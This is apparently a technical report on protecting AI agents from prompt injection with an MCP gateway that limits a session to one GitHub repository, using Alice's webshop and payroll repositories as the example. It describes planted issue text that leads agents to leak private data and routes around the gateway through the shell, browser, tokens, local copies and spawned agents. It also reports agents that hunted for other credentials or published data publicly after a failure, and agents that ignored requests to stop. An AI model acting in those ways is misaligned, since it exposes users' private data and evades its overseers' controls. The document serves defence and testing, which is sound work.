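Most of the protection comes from the list of tools. Shavit prefers the version that also checks arguments and exempts lookups, and describes it as blocking 8.8% of ordinary tasks at 4.3% attack success. The audit blocks calls to unplanned tools but only flags calls with unexpected arguments. The 4.3% figure counts flagged calls as stopped, while the 8.8% figure leaves them out, so both hold only if something reviews the flags. If the gateway refuses flagged calls, it interrupts 25.4% of ordinary tasks. If it lets them through, attack success returns to roughly 9.6%.

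Whether the argument check is worth having depends on how common attacks are. Suppose Alice's company gives its agents 10,000 tasks and attackers target 100 of them. Checking only tools, with lookups exempt, would let about 10 attacks succeed and interrupt about 870 of the other 9,900 tasks. Adding the argument check would reduce the successful attacks to about 4 but interrupt about 2,500 of those other tasks. That is about 310 more interruptions for each additional attack prevented. If attackers targeted 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks, the ratio would fall to about 28. The company might accept either ratio to protect its payroll, but probably not to protect a list of open issues.

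When the policy checked arguments and exempted lookups, adding the reviewing model reduced the share of tasks interrupted from 27.6% to 21.1%, measured on one of three sets of plans. The model approved none of the 226 harmful calls that reached it. Each review took about 3.6 seconds, as did writing the plan at the start of a task. Comparing a call with the plan took less than a hundredth of a millisecond.

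A simpler defence did nearly as well. AgentDojo includes a tool filter that uses a model to pick the relevant tools before the agent starts. In live runs on the same tasks, 6.5% of attacks succeeded with the filter. The agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 67.1% it completed without any defence.

For Alice, the exemption for lookups would be a mistake. A call that reads `payroll` only looks up her own data, so the audit would let it pass, while a one-repository rule would refuse it. Shavit relies on catching the later step that sends the data out. But if Alice has asked the agent to answer an issue in `webshop`, the plan already includes the tool for posting comments. The plan cannot fix the wording of the answer in advance, so the agent could put a salary in it.

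### Progent, CaMeL and FIDES

These build on three systems from 2025. Progent checks each call's tool and arguments against rules that a language model can write for the task and update as the task proceeds. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads untrusted data, then tracks where each value in the program came from. FIDES applies information-flow control.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collects the AgentDojo results that developers reported for their own defences. Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% without a defence, and used almost three times as many tokens.

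Later tests were much less favourable on utility. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. A defence can therefore do well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require replanning. The content the agent reads there also includes instructions it should follow, such as an error message telling it to pull the latest changes before pushing its own.

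| Defence, with GPT-4o | Utility without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack and completed no task. This result may be partly unfair to CaMeL. *AutoDojo* (2026) excludes it from its own tests on this benchmark because CaMeL would need extensive policies written for each group of tasks. DRIFT performed best of the four defences in the table, and some of the researchers behind AgentDyn also developed DRIFT. Still, the tool filter's utility collapsed here after the filter had caused no loss of utility on AgentDojo, which is a good reason to distrust utility figures from simple tasks.

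Suresh and Gao found a smaller loss when they ran Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Without attacks, the agent completed 66 of the 97 tasks, ten fewer than with AgentCap. Progent's model had often limited arguments to the values it predicted, but the agent needed others.

Later work offers less evidence about how FIDES performs, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that its deployed form treats unlabelled data as trusted, which is the riskier default. *APPA* (2026), a later information-flow system, adds ways for an agent to recover after a denial. When the researchers removed its recovery plans, utility on a benchmark of office work dropped to 35%, and there were still no successful attacks. How much work an agent completes therefore depends on what it can do after a denial as well as on how many denials it gets.

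### Attackers who know the defence

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo use a fixed set of attacks, written without knowledge of the defence. Narisetty and colleagues note that such tests have badly misled researchers before. Twelve earlier defences tried to detect planted text or train models to ignore it, and most were reported to have attack success rates near zero. When other researchers designed attacks against each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

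Such an attack has an obvious target in Progent, which uses tool results to update its rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text in those results may loosen the rules. Narisetty and colleagues therefore wrote text that presented the malicious action as a harmless step that someone had already approved. They tested it on part of AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and averaged three runs. The attack success rate was 25.8% without Progent. With Progent, it was 4.2% for the standard attack and 2.6% for the new one.

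Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, call this the only published test of a policy-based monitor against an adaptive attack, although Progent's developers had attacked their own system in a similar way. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one and so was not a hard test. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. With Progent, utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about fifteen times as many language model calls.

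The standard attacks also work less often against newer models. In Shavit's live pilot with GPT-5.2, the agent followed the planted instruction in none of 20 runs, so the audit had nothing to prevent. That is a small sample, since an attack that works one time in ten would fail in all 20 runs about 12% of the time. But Li and colleagues also found that, with no defence, attacks succeeded only 5.0% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suspect that developers have trained recent models on these well-known attacks.

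The gateway is still needed because a model's resistance, unlike a check on repository names, depends heavily on who writes the attack. GPT-5.4, which Suresh and Gao ran with its reasoning turned off, still followed a third of the planted instructions. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports success rates above 90% for carefully written attacks on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash when the agents chose their actions one step at a time.

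### What this means for a one-repository rule

A search found no tests of a one-repository rule on real GitHub work. The closest is AgentDyn, which has 20 GitHub tasks, but it simulates GitHub, and none of its defences restricts the agent to one repository. GPT-4o completed 11 of the 20 tasks without a defence and 3 with the tool filter. According to *AutoDojo*, the user's request doesn't fully specify the actions or arguments in 13 of the 20 tasks. A plan made in advance is most likely to be wrong on these tasks.

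Success rates from a simulator may also poorly predict success rates on GitHub. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) ran attacks in live GitHub workflows and compared the outcomes with simulators' predictions. AgentDojo's simulation failed to predict 10 of the 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, and it predicted success for 8 of the 55 that GitHub's own restrictions stopped. The difference came from details of the machine that runs the workflow, such as a credential left in a configuration file, which AgentDojo was never meant to reproduce.

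Some of these results should still apply to a rule that binds an agent to one repository. AgentCap performs more complex operations in a fraction of a millisecond, so comparing two repository names should cause negligible delay unless the gateway adds a slow network connection. The attacks that got past AgentCap suggest that the rule will fail mainly when it does not cover a call or misidentifies the repository the call touches.

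Progent, the tool filter and the intent-graph audit complete fewer tasks largely because a model wrongly guesses what the user's request will require. Declared binding avoids this loss because nobody has to guess which tools or arguments the agent will need. However, it blocks every task that needs a second repository, and none of these studies measures how common such tasks are.

A team could find out from its own records by replaying past sessions against the rule, as Shavit replayed AgentDojo's, and counting those in which the agent used more than one repository for legitimate work. The team would not need to run attacks or put new software in front of the agent. For Alice, the count might be a handful of sessions a month, all of them to compare `webshop` with `pricing`, or it might be half of everything she asks.

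## Tests for gaps: requests the rule does not see

A team that relies on the one-repository rule can check on its own gateway whether the proof's assumptions are true. It can start safely with a test account that has a public repository called `webshop` and a private one called `payroll`, which contains a made-up phrase that appears nowhere else. The team binds a session to `webshop`, sends calls through the gateway and searches the results for the phrase. If the phrase turns up, the team has found a gap. The test covers only the calls the team sends, so these should differ in how they identify a repository.

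### Tools and the repositories they name

The gateway has to work out R(c), the set of repositories a call touches, mostly from the call's arguments. GitHub documents those arguments for version 1.4.0 of its MCP server, from June 2026. The table gives a safe decision for each of eleven of the tools in a session bound to `alice/webshop`.

| Tool | What the arguments say about the repository | Safe decision |
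|---|---|---|
| `get_repository_tree` | Owner and name, both required | Forward if both match |
| `issue_read` | Owner and name, both required | Forward if both match, but refuse requests for sub-issues |
| `search_issues` | Owner and name, both optional, and a free-text query | Forward if both are present and match, and the query names no other repository or owner |
| `list_notifications` | Owner and name, both optional | Forward if both are present and match |
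| `list_discussions` | Owner required, name optional | Forward if both are present and match |
| `get_notification_details` | Nothing, only a notification ID | Refuse |
| `projects_get` | An optional owner, but no repository | Refuse |
| `create_gist` | Nothing | Refuse |
| `discussion_comment_write` | Owner and name, required only for adding a comment or replying | Forward new comments if both match, and refuse changes that rely on a comment ID |
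| `sub_issue_write` | Owner and name of the parent issue, but only an ID for the sub-issue | Refuse unless the gateway has looked up the ID |
| `assign_copilot_to_issue` | Owner and name, both required | Refuse unless something else limits the second agent |

Optional arguments are the easiest gap to overlook. If the agent calls `list_discussions` without naming a repository, the server queries the whole organisation. An interceptor that checks the repository name only when one is present would forward that call.

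A search query can also name a repository, because GitHub's search syntax includes a `repo:` filter. A call to `search_issues` could therefore name `webshop` in its owner and repository arguments but `payroll` in its query. GitHub states that filling in the owner and repository limits the results to that repository, but it doesn't say what happens when the query names a different one. A team should refuse such queries until it has tested this on its own version of the server.

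An ID is harder to check because the gateway has to query GitHub to find out which repository it belongs to. When an agent edits a discussion comment, the ID determines which comment changes, and the owner and repository names are optional. The agent could still supply `alice` and `webshop`, and the call would pass a check on names even if the comment were in another repository. A gateway could look up each ID first, but then its refusals should be identical whether or not the item exists.

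A call that names only the permitted repository can still return text from another one. GitHub lets an issue have sub-issues in other repositories, and `issue_read` has a method that lists them. If Alice has made a private `payroll` issue a sub-issue of one in `webshop`, a request that names only `webshop` might return the private issue's title. An after hook could remove such entries from the result, or the gateway could refuse that one method.

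Most teams can avoid much of this work by leaving out tools they can't bind to a repository. GitHub (2025) introduced a header, `X-MCP-Tools`, that limits its hosted server to the listed tools. GitHub's example enables only `get_file_contents` and `issue_read`. The gateway should set this header itself, because an agent that can edit the client's configuration could otherwise restore the excluded tools.

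### Letter case, renames, forks and submodules

If a rule prohibits `payroll` using a case-sensitive comparison, it would let `Payroll` through, and GitHub would open the same repository. The same comparison does little harm in a rule that permits only `webshop`.

Renaming a repository can cause a problem later. Suppose Alice renames `webshop` to `store`. GitHub redirects requests for the old name, so a session bound to `webshop` still works, although the gateway refuses calls that use the new name. If Alice later creates a private repository named `webshop`, the redirect ends, and the policy she wrote for a public project now allows access to a private one. The gateway could avoid this by binding the session to GitHub's numeric ID for the repository, which stays the same after a rename, but it would then need a reliable way to match names to IDs.

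A fork is a copy of a repository with its own owner and usually the same name. The rule treats it as a separate repository if the interceptor compares owners. This is the safe decision, but it blocks the usual way of contributing to someone else's project, which is to change a fork and then open a pull request in the original.

A submodule is a link from one repository to a particular commit in another. If the agent lists the files in `webshop` through GitHub's API, it gets the link but not the other repository's files. The agent downloads those files by running `git`, and that request normally doesn't go through an MCP gateway.

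### Missing arguments in Docker's policies

According to Docker, a Cedar policy that depends on an argument doesn't match when that argument is missing from the call. If the policy is a `permit`, the gateway then denies the call by default, but a `forbid` doesn't block it.

Suppose the agent uses `search_issues` to search for "refund" and gives no owner or repository. If the only statement for tool calls is a `permit` that requires `alice` and `webshop`, the gateway denies the search because nothing permits it.

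Now suppose the administrator allows everything and tries to prohibit only `payroll`:

```cedar
permit (principal, action, resource);

forbid (principal, action == MCP::Action::"invokeTool", resource)
when {
  resource in MCP::Server::"github" &&
  context has args &&
  context.args has owner &&
  context.args has repo &&
  context.args.owner == "alice" &&
  context.args.repo == "payroll"
};
```

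A call to read an issue in `payroll` matches the `forbid`, so the gateway denies it. The search for "refund" has no `owner` or `repo`, so only the `permit` matches and the gateway forwards the call. If Alice's token covers `payroll`, GitHub can include private issues in the results. A call with malformed arguments can also get past the `forbid`, because Docker leaves those arguments out of the policy check, although the tool server may then reject the call.

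An administrator who wants to keep the broad `permit` can reverse the condition, so that the `forbid` covers every GitHub call that doesn't clearly name `webshop`:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == MCP::Action::"invokeTool", resource)
when {
  resource in MCP::Server::"github" &&
  !(context has args &&
    context.args has owner &&
    context.args has repo &&
    context.args.owner == "alice" &&
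    context.args.repo == "webshop")
};
```

The search call lacks the arguments, so the part in brackets is false. The exclamation mark negates that part, so the condition is true and the gateway denies the call.

This version still has gaps that a narrow `permit` would not have. The `forbid` applies only to tool calls, but an MCP server can also offer resources, which are files or other data that a client reads by address. Docker treats reading a resource as a separate action, so the broad `permit` would allow it. The `forbid` also depends on the name a developer gave the server when registering it. Docker warns that rules for an existing server must match every name it has, so this `forbid` would not cover a second registration of GitHub's server as `github-work`.

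GitHub's own gateway may have a similar gap for resources. GitHub's documentation for version 0.3.1 says that the gateway forwards methods other than listing and calling tools "as-is". That may mean only that the gateway doesn't change their format, but a team whose servers offer resources should test whether the repository limit applies to those resources.

The team has to send the calls in these tests because comparing tool lists isn't enough. Docker's policies don't filter the lists, so an agent may be offered a tool that the gateway would refuse.

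### Routes around the gateway

Even a perfect check on tool calls cannot stop requests that never reach the gateway. In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, Greenberg repeats a story that Michael Forrester of the consultancy Accenture told at a conference. An employee wanted an agent to send email, but the company had not given the agent an email tool. The agent wrote a script that sent the message through Outlook, using the employee's access. Nobody had attacked the agent, and Forrester did not consider the incident a security violation.

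The story is a single anecdote, but the method that Greenberg draws from it is useful. A team starts with an action it wants to control, lists every way the agent could perform it and notes whose identity the service would check each time. For reading `payroll` on Alice's laptop, the list might look like this:

| Route | Whose access counts | What could close the route |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call through the gateway | The gateway's token | The one-repository rule |
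| `gh` or a script in the shell | Alice's GitHub login | A container without that login, and a firewall |
| Browser | Alice's signed-in account | A separate browser profile that is not signed in |
| Token in an environment variable | Whatever that token covers | Removing the token or limiting it to `webshop` |
| Copy of `payroll` on the disk | Alice's account on the laptop | A container that holds only the files of `webshop` |
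| Email tool | Alice's mailbox | Leaving the tool out of the session |

The last two routes don't involve GitHub at the time of the theft. Developers often keep copies of several repositories in neighbouring folders, and GitHub emails new issue comments to people who follow a repository. Greenberg advises teams to let the service itself refuse the action, which on GitHub means using a scoped token. This is good advice for the shell once Alice's own login has been removed, but it can't protect a file that GitHub has already delivered.

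*The layer the agent cannot reach* (2026) quotes Alcides Fonseca, who built Fronteira, an MCP proxy that checks each tool call against fixed rules. He found that agents read files, browse the internet and call APIs directly, without going through the proxy, and he called Fronteira "useless for day-to-day security" in such a setup. His criticism is more credible because he had reason to defend his own work. It applies mainly to agents with free use of a computer, because an agent in a locked-down container may have no way around the proxy.

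GitHub's proxy for its command-line tool, `gh`, matches each request to the equivalent MCP tool and applies the gateway's policy. According to GitHub's documentation for version 0.3.1, the proxy recognises about 25 patterns of web address, as well as queries in GraphQL, a language that lets a client ask for several kinds of data in one request. GitHub's API has hundreds of addresses, so a team should test what the proxy does with a request that fits none of the patterns. It should also test a GraphQL query that names two repositories, and test `git` separately, because downloading a repository with `git` doesn't use the API. The proxy can enforce the policy only if a firewall stops programs from bypassing the proxy.

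Tool servers can make connections that the agent's own restrictions don't cover. Wirken, an open-source gateway that connects agents to messaging apps, runs shell commands in a container with no network access, but the MCP servers it starts still make their own outbound connections (Pogorelec, *Wirken*, 2026). Docker's sandbox has a related limit, since tool servers that a developer runs locally are outside it, on the host machine. An administrator can prohibit registering such servers. Otherwise, the team has to check what each server can reach as well as what the agent can.

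### Sessions that share state or hand work on

Shared locks and saved notes can connect sessions that should be separate. A team can test for shared locks by opening two sessions at once, each bound to a different repository, and for saved notes by checking whether a third session can reproduce a phrase from an earlier one.

Approvals can leak between sessions in the same way. Wirken asks for permission the first time an agent tries to change something, and stores the answer. Pogorelec reports that in a shared channel, one person's approval covers every sender until it expires. If Alice's colleague Bob approves an action in the morning, a message from someone else in the channel could trigger it that afternoon without a new prompt.

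An agent can also act outside its session by starting another agent. GitHub's `assign_copilot_to_issue` tool assigns an issue to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, and accepts custom instructions. The call names `webshop`, so a check on repository names allows it. Copilot's later calls don't pass through Alice's gateway, and the instructions may contain text from a planted issue. The one-repository rule then holds only if Copilot's own access is limited to `webshop`.

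`actions_run_trigger` has the same problem because it starts an automated job with its own credentials. If the job has a token for other repositories, as the workflow in GitLost did, it could print private text to its log. The agent could then read the log through `get_job_logs` with a call that names only `webshop`. A team can block both tools by default and allow specific workflows after checking which credentials they use.

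Some gateways let the caller choose its policy. AI Agent Gateway, an open-source product from Tuskira, groups permissions into profiles. An agent sends a gateway key and a profile name with every request, and the gateway checks whether that profile may use the requested tool. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* (2026) warns that a key with no profile attached lets the caller name any profile.

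Suppose Alice's company has one profile for sorting issues in `webshop` and another for running the payroll. With an unbound key, an agent meant to sort issues could request the payroll profile and the gateway would accept it, even if both profiles are written correctly. An administrator can prevent this by attaching the issue-sorting profile to the key. To test the binding, the team sends a request with that key and the name of the payroll profile. The gateway should refuse or ignore that profile.

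However, binding the key does not restrict the agent to one repository. Tuskira's profiles, as Help Net Security describes them, control which tools an agent may use, but the same tool can read both `webshop` and `payroll`. A team would still need to check the tool call's arguments or use a separate scoped token for each profile.

### Faults in the gateway

An attacker who takes control of a gateway can switch off any rule it enforces. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026) describes a flaw this serious in Docker's MCP gateway. The gateway read settings from a label on a container image, the package from which it starts a tool server, and used them in the command that started the container. A malicious label could add its own settings, which could let an attacker access the host machine's files and run programs there with full administrative rights.

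The flaw affected versions from 0.21.0 up to, but not including, 0.42.2, according to Eventus Security's *Docker MCP Gateway Vulnerability Bypasses Container Isolation*. This includes version 0.41.0, from March 2026. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) dates the report to Docker to 20 May and the coordinated publication to 24 June. An advisory circulated by CERT-RENATER, the security team of France's research and education network, rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10. With Docker's fix, the gateway takes only descriptive information from the label.

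An attacker could not have exploited this flaw with a planted issue alone, because the gateway also had to load a malicious image, from a user's reference or a catalogue. But the consequences would have gone well beyond one repository, since someone with full control of the host could read the gateway's token, change the stored name of the bound repository or replace the interceptor.

An earlier flaw would have affected the rule less. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers versions up to 0.27.0 when the gateway listens on a network port. A malicious website could use a visitor's browser to send requests to the tool servers behind the gateway. Because those requests still went through the gateway, a declared binding to `webshop` should have kept them out of `payroll`, but with first-use binding the website might have chosen the repository.

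Docker fixed both flaws, so an audit should include the gateway's version. We can't infer from two reports how many other flaws exist. A team should also limit who can add tool servers, and that limit should cover the agent. Docker's gateway has a built-in tool for adding servers, `mcp-add`, and its policies treat calls to that tool separately from calls to ordinary servers.

### What the rule costs, and how to relax it

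Closing these gaps makes the rule block more requests. An agent bound to `webshop` then can't search the organisation for an earlier report of the same bug, read a project board that covers several repositories, or contribute through a fork. It also can't trace a wrong price from `webshop` into the private library `pricing`.

Some of the problems that access rules cause may go unnoticed. Saxton (2026), in *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing*, describes building a search tool for his agents and forgetting to add it to their list of permitted tools. Their instructions told them to fall back on an older tool, which was permitted. Saxton expected every agent would have done so and returned results that looked fine. He discovered the mistake on the first day of a two-week trial, when he ran a job with its normal permissions. All his earlier checks, including a direct call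 to the service, had passed.

Alice could have the same problem with a refusal. If the gateway blocks `pricing`, the agent might look only at `webshop` and give a plausible but wrong explanation for the price. To find such cases, a team should run ordinary tasks under the rule and again without restrictions in a test account, then compare the answers, not just the number of completed tasks.

One way to relax the rule is to declare a set of repositories, B, instead of a single one. The gateway then allows a call if R(c) is not empty and every repository in it belongs to B. GitHub's gateway already accepts a list of repositories that the agent may read. With B = {`alice/webshop`, `alice/pricing`}, the agent can investigate the price but still can't open `payroll`.

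With the wider set, data can move from any repository in the set to any other, so a set of n repositories has n(n − 1) possible leaks. One repository has none, two have 2 and five have 20. In Alice's set, the dangerous leak is from the private `pricing` to the public `webshop`. She could prevent it by letting the agent read both repositories but write only to `pricing`. If her team can't separate read access from write access, it should at least avoid putting public and private repositories in the same set.

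Another way is to ask a person before each call outside the bound repository. This suits rare exceptions that nobody can predict, but the rule then depends on that person paying attention. The prompt also has to appear at the right moment. Wirken requests approval only for changes, so a similar design would never ask Alice before the agent reads `payroll`. Once she has approved a read from `pricing`, the gateway should refuse writes to `webshop` or ask her to approve the text of each one.

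Starting a new session for the second repository keeps the full guarantee, as long as the new session begins without notes from the first. The agent can no longer compare the two repositories directly, and Alice has to pass along what it needs in a summary, which she should write herself. If the first agent writes it, a planted instruction from `webshop` could reach the session that has access to `pricing`, and a summary going the other way could include private code.

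## How denials are reported and logged

When the gateway refuses a request for `payroll`, it must answer the agent and keep a record for whoever runs the gateway. The agent needs enough information to continue its task or tell Alice that it can't. An investigator needs more, including who was working, which rule applied and which repository the agent asked for.

### What the agent receives

MCP has two ways to report a failed tool call. A tool execution error is an ordinary tool result with `isError` set to true and a text explanation. A protocol error replaces the result with a numeric code and a message, and covers faulty requests, such as a call to an unknown tool. According to Model Context Protocol, clients should pass tool execution errors to the model and may pass on protocol errors. But Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers of tool servers, states that the model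 never sees a protocol error.

A refusal works better as a tool execution error, which is what Docker's lock returns. For Alice's session, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Refused: this session is bound to alice/webshop. Do not retry or use another route. Continue with alice/webshop, or tell the user what is missing."
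    }],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The protocol's developers moved invalid arguments from protocol errors to tool results for a similar reason, because a model can correct a mistake only if it receives the explanation. The developers' guide also lists no error code for a policy refusal. If a gateway used the general code for an internal error, a working rule would look like a crash.

The third option is silent filtering, in which the gateway removes items from a result without notifying the agent. GitHub's integrity filter works this way. If `webshop` has seven open issues and the filter removes three, the agent receives four, with no sign that any are missing.

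| Answer | What the model receives | Likely next step | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool execution error | The refusal and its reason | Continue with `webshop` or inform Alice | The agent may look for another route |
| Protocol error | Possibly nothing | Depends on the host | The agent may be unable to explain the failure |
| Silent filtering | A shorter list | Continue as if the list were complete | Alice may get a wrong answer without a warning |

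The advantage of silence is that an agent won't try to get around a refusal it doesn't know about. Silence is reasonable for a stranger's issue that the agent never asked for by name, but it is a poor answer to a request for a particular file in `payroll`, because an empty result would suggest that the file is empty or missing.

A gateway can also hide whole tools based on the caller's authorisation, but the protocol does not allow the list of tools to change as a side effect of earlier requests on the same connection. So if a policy forbids pull requests in `webshop` after the agent has read `pricing`, the gateway should leave `create_pull_request` in the list and refuse the call.

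### What agents do after a refusal

Agents often repeat a refused call, but less often when the denial includes an explanation. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. In one group of runs, the agent received only a notice that the call had not been executed. In another, it also received the broken rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm.

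| Result over 1,390 runs in each group | Bare denial | Denial with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | 34 | 48 |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The explanation raised the share of denied actions that the agent later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. The difference in completed tasks could be due to chance. Alice's agent would benefit less, because the agent in the experiment could resolve many of the denials by looking something up or asking the customer. Nothing Alice's agent does in a session bound to `webshop` will make `payroll` permissible, so the useful part of the message for her is the advice to stop asking.

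An agent can also pass a good explanation of a denial on to the user. *NOMOS* (2026) describes an airline agent whose first booking attempt failed because the data was badly formatted. The agent retried without telling the customer, and the gateway blocked the second attempt because the customer's confirmation covered only the first. The agent then told the customer that an automated policy had blocked the booking, and it named the rule when it handed the case to a human colleague. This is a single case, but it meets the standard in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for when agents should hold back. Under that standard, an agent that cannot use a necessary tool should report the problem, and must not work around it and present the result as complete.

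Some agents look for another route when something blocks them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Both agents met an ordinary failure, not a gateway's refusal. The examples come from Anthropic's own work, and Anthropic uses them to promote auto mode and gives no rate for such behaviour. They are still good reason to close the routes around a gateway before relying on its refusals.

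Asking the agent to stop is also unreliable. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) used a server's login message to ask AI agents to withdraw, although their credentials still worked. Among agents that received the message, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 55% to 75% of runs. When the request appeared in a command's output mid-task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never mentioned it or stopped, while Gemini stopped 80% of the time. These are older models, and a gateway's refusal is harder to overlook because the result contains nothing else.

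Munirathinam also tested an interceptor that ended the agent's run when the stop signal appeared, and it succeeded in all 120 runs. The design guarantees that result, but it is the right fallback for an agent that keeps trying after refusals. Anthropic combines the two approaches. When Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not bypass the block. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the process if nobody is available. A mistaken refusal usually leads to only one retry, although a stranger could exploit the limit, as with AgentCap.

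### What existing systems record

When GitHub's integrity filter removes an item, the gateway writes a `DIFC_FILTERED` event (DIFC stands for decentralised information-flow control) to `gateway.jsonl`. GitHub lists six fields for the event: the server, the tool, the user, the reason, the item's integrity tags and its author's relationship to the repository. The user is the person who wrote the filtered content, not the person whose agent requested it. The command `gh aw logs --filtered-integrity` downloads only the runs that contain these events, so a team can check whether the filter is removing more than it should.

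GitHub's gateway can also send a trace of each tool call to a monitoring system. The specification requires the trace to include the server, the method, the tool and the HTTP status code, but not the arguments. Traces of a request for `payroll` and one for `webshop` could therefore differ only in the status code. Even the status code may be the same, because a refusal sent as a tool result is normally a successful HTTP response.

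Docker turns on call logging in its demonstration with `--log-calls` and `--verbose`. When the lock script blocks a call, it prints the bound repository and the blocked one. Docker also gives a one-line hook that prints a call's arguments before the call runs. Another script, `audit-logger.sh`, runs after each call to log the response and flag sensitive data. It probably never runs for a refused call, because the tool server hasn't sent a response.

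Databricks records calls in a table that administrators can query. Its tutorial shows how to count calls by service, tool name and status code. Those counts are enough to check a policy that blocks writes, because the tool name shows whether a call is a write, but not a rule that limits an agent to one repository, because the agent uses the same tool for the allowed repository and any other.

| Record | Are the refused call's arguments in it? |
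|---|---|
| GitHub's `DIFC_FILTERED` event | Not among the listed fields |
| GitHub's traces | Not among the required fields |
| Docker's lock script | Only the requested repository |
| Docker's one-line before hook | Yes |
| Databricks' sample query | No |

### A sample denial record

For Alice's session, a useful record of the refused read might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-16T09:14:07Z",
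  "session": "s-7f3a91",
  "user": "alice",
  "agent": "issue-helper",
  "tool": "get_file_contents",
  "bound_repository": "alice/webshop",
  "requested_repository": "alice/payroll",
  "rule": "one-repository",
  "rule_version": "3",
  "decision": "deny",
  "reason": "requested repository is not the bound repository"
}
```

The gateway has to create the session identifier itself, since MCP no longer supplies one. It should take the user's and agent's names from the key the client signed in with. The client also sends its own name with each request, but Zuplo warns in a glossary of the protocol that nobody verifies this name, so any program could claim to be `issue-helper`.

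An investigator can use this record to establish when the agent requested `payroll`, which tool it used, whose session it was in and which version of the rule applied. The call exposed nothing if the gateway worked as designed.

The record doesn't show why the agent requested the file. Alice may have asked for it, the model may have made a mistake, or a stranger may have planted the instruction. To find out, the investigator also needs the permitted calls from the same session. If the agent read issue 17 two seconds earlier, the investigator can open that issue and look for instructions. If the text came from an email or from the prompt, the gateway may have no record of it, and the investigator can find it only in the host's conversation.

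Nor does a denial prove that `payroll` stayed private, because the agent may have reached the same file by a route outside the gateway.

The gateway should write its decision before it forwards a permitted call. Sankar and colleagues' system does this and adds the outcome afterwards. If the gateway crashes in between, an investigator will still know that the call may have gone through. Under GitHub's specification, if the monitoring system that receives traces is unreachable, the gateway keeps serving calls and logs a warning. That is sensible for performance monitoring, but a team that needs a complete audit should refuse any call it can't record.

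### Running a rule in log-only mode

A team can first have the gateway evaluate the rule and record the result without blocking anything. ScopeBlind's open-source gateway *protect-mcp* starts in such a mode by default, named shadow mode. It logs every tool call and forwards them all until someone adds a policy and the `--enforce` option.

Alice's team could run this mode for a few weeks to count the legitimate sessions that need a second repository. The records must keep the rule's verdict separate from what the gateway did. In ScopeBlind's sample line, the decision is `allow`, with a reason code for observation, because the gateway let the call through. To trial the one-repository rule, the team would need another field, such as `would_deny`, to find the calls the rule would have denied.

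Log-only mode doesn't fully predict what will happen under enforcement, because it lets an agent read `pricing` and carry on with its task, while a refusal may lead the agent to retry, give up or try `gh`. *POLAR* (2026), which checks calls against a formal description of the task's domain, can use the same verdict to block a call, ask for consent or only log it. *POLAR* withholds its comparison of the three because the archived results conflicted with the submitted table.

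The mode also offers no protection while it is on, so the team should run the trial with a scoped token or in repositories without secrets. When the mode is the default, the team may leave it on by accident. One forbidden call in the test account will show whether the gateway is enforcing anything.

### Telling a misconfigured policy from an attack

Most denied calls are probably not attacks. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, included at least one denial. *POLAR*'s log contains 150 refusals of one model's calls to a single tool for returning delivered goods, and the log doesn't show which of those calls would have done harm.

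A policy can block the steps needed to satisfy it. *NOMOS* turns written company policies into rules that check tool calls. One candidate rule blocked every tool, including the two that look up the customer for authentication, until the agent had authenticated the customer. The same fault appeared in 4 of 53 candidate rules for the retail tasks. Such a rule would block the agent in every session, however harmless the request.

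The rule version in the record helps the team find faults of this kind. If refusals begin right after a new version and affect many users, the policy is the first thing to check. If they begin after Alice renames `webshop` to `store`, and all concern `alice/store`, the gateway is probably still comparing the old name. An attack is more likely when an agent reads a stranger's issue and then asks for several private repositories unrelated to its task. None of these patterns is conclusive, because a planted issue in a busy project can affect many sessions at once. The team can repeat the task in a test account, several times with the suspicious issue and several times without it, since the model's response can vary.

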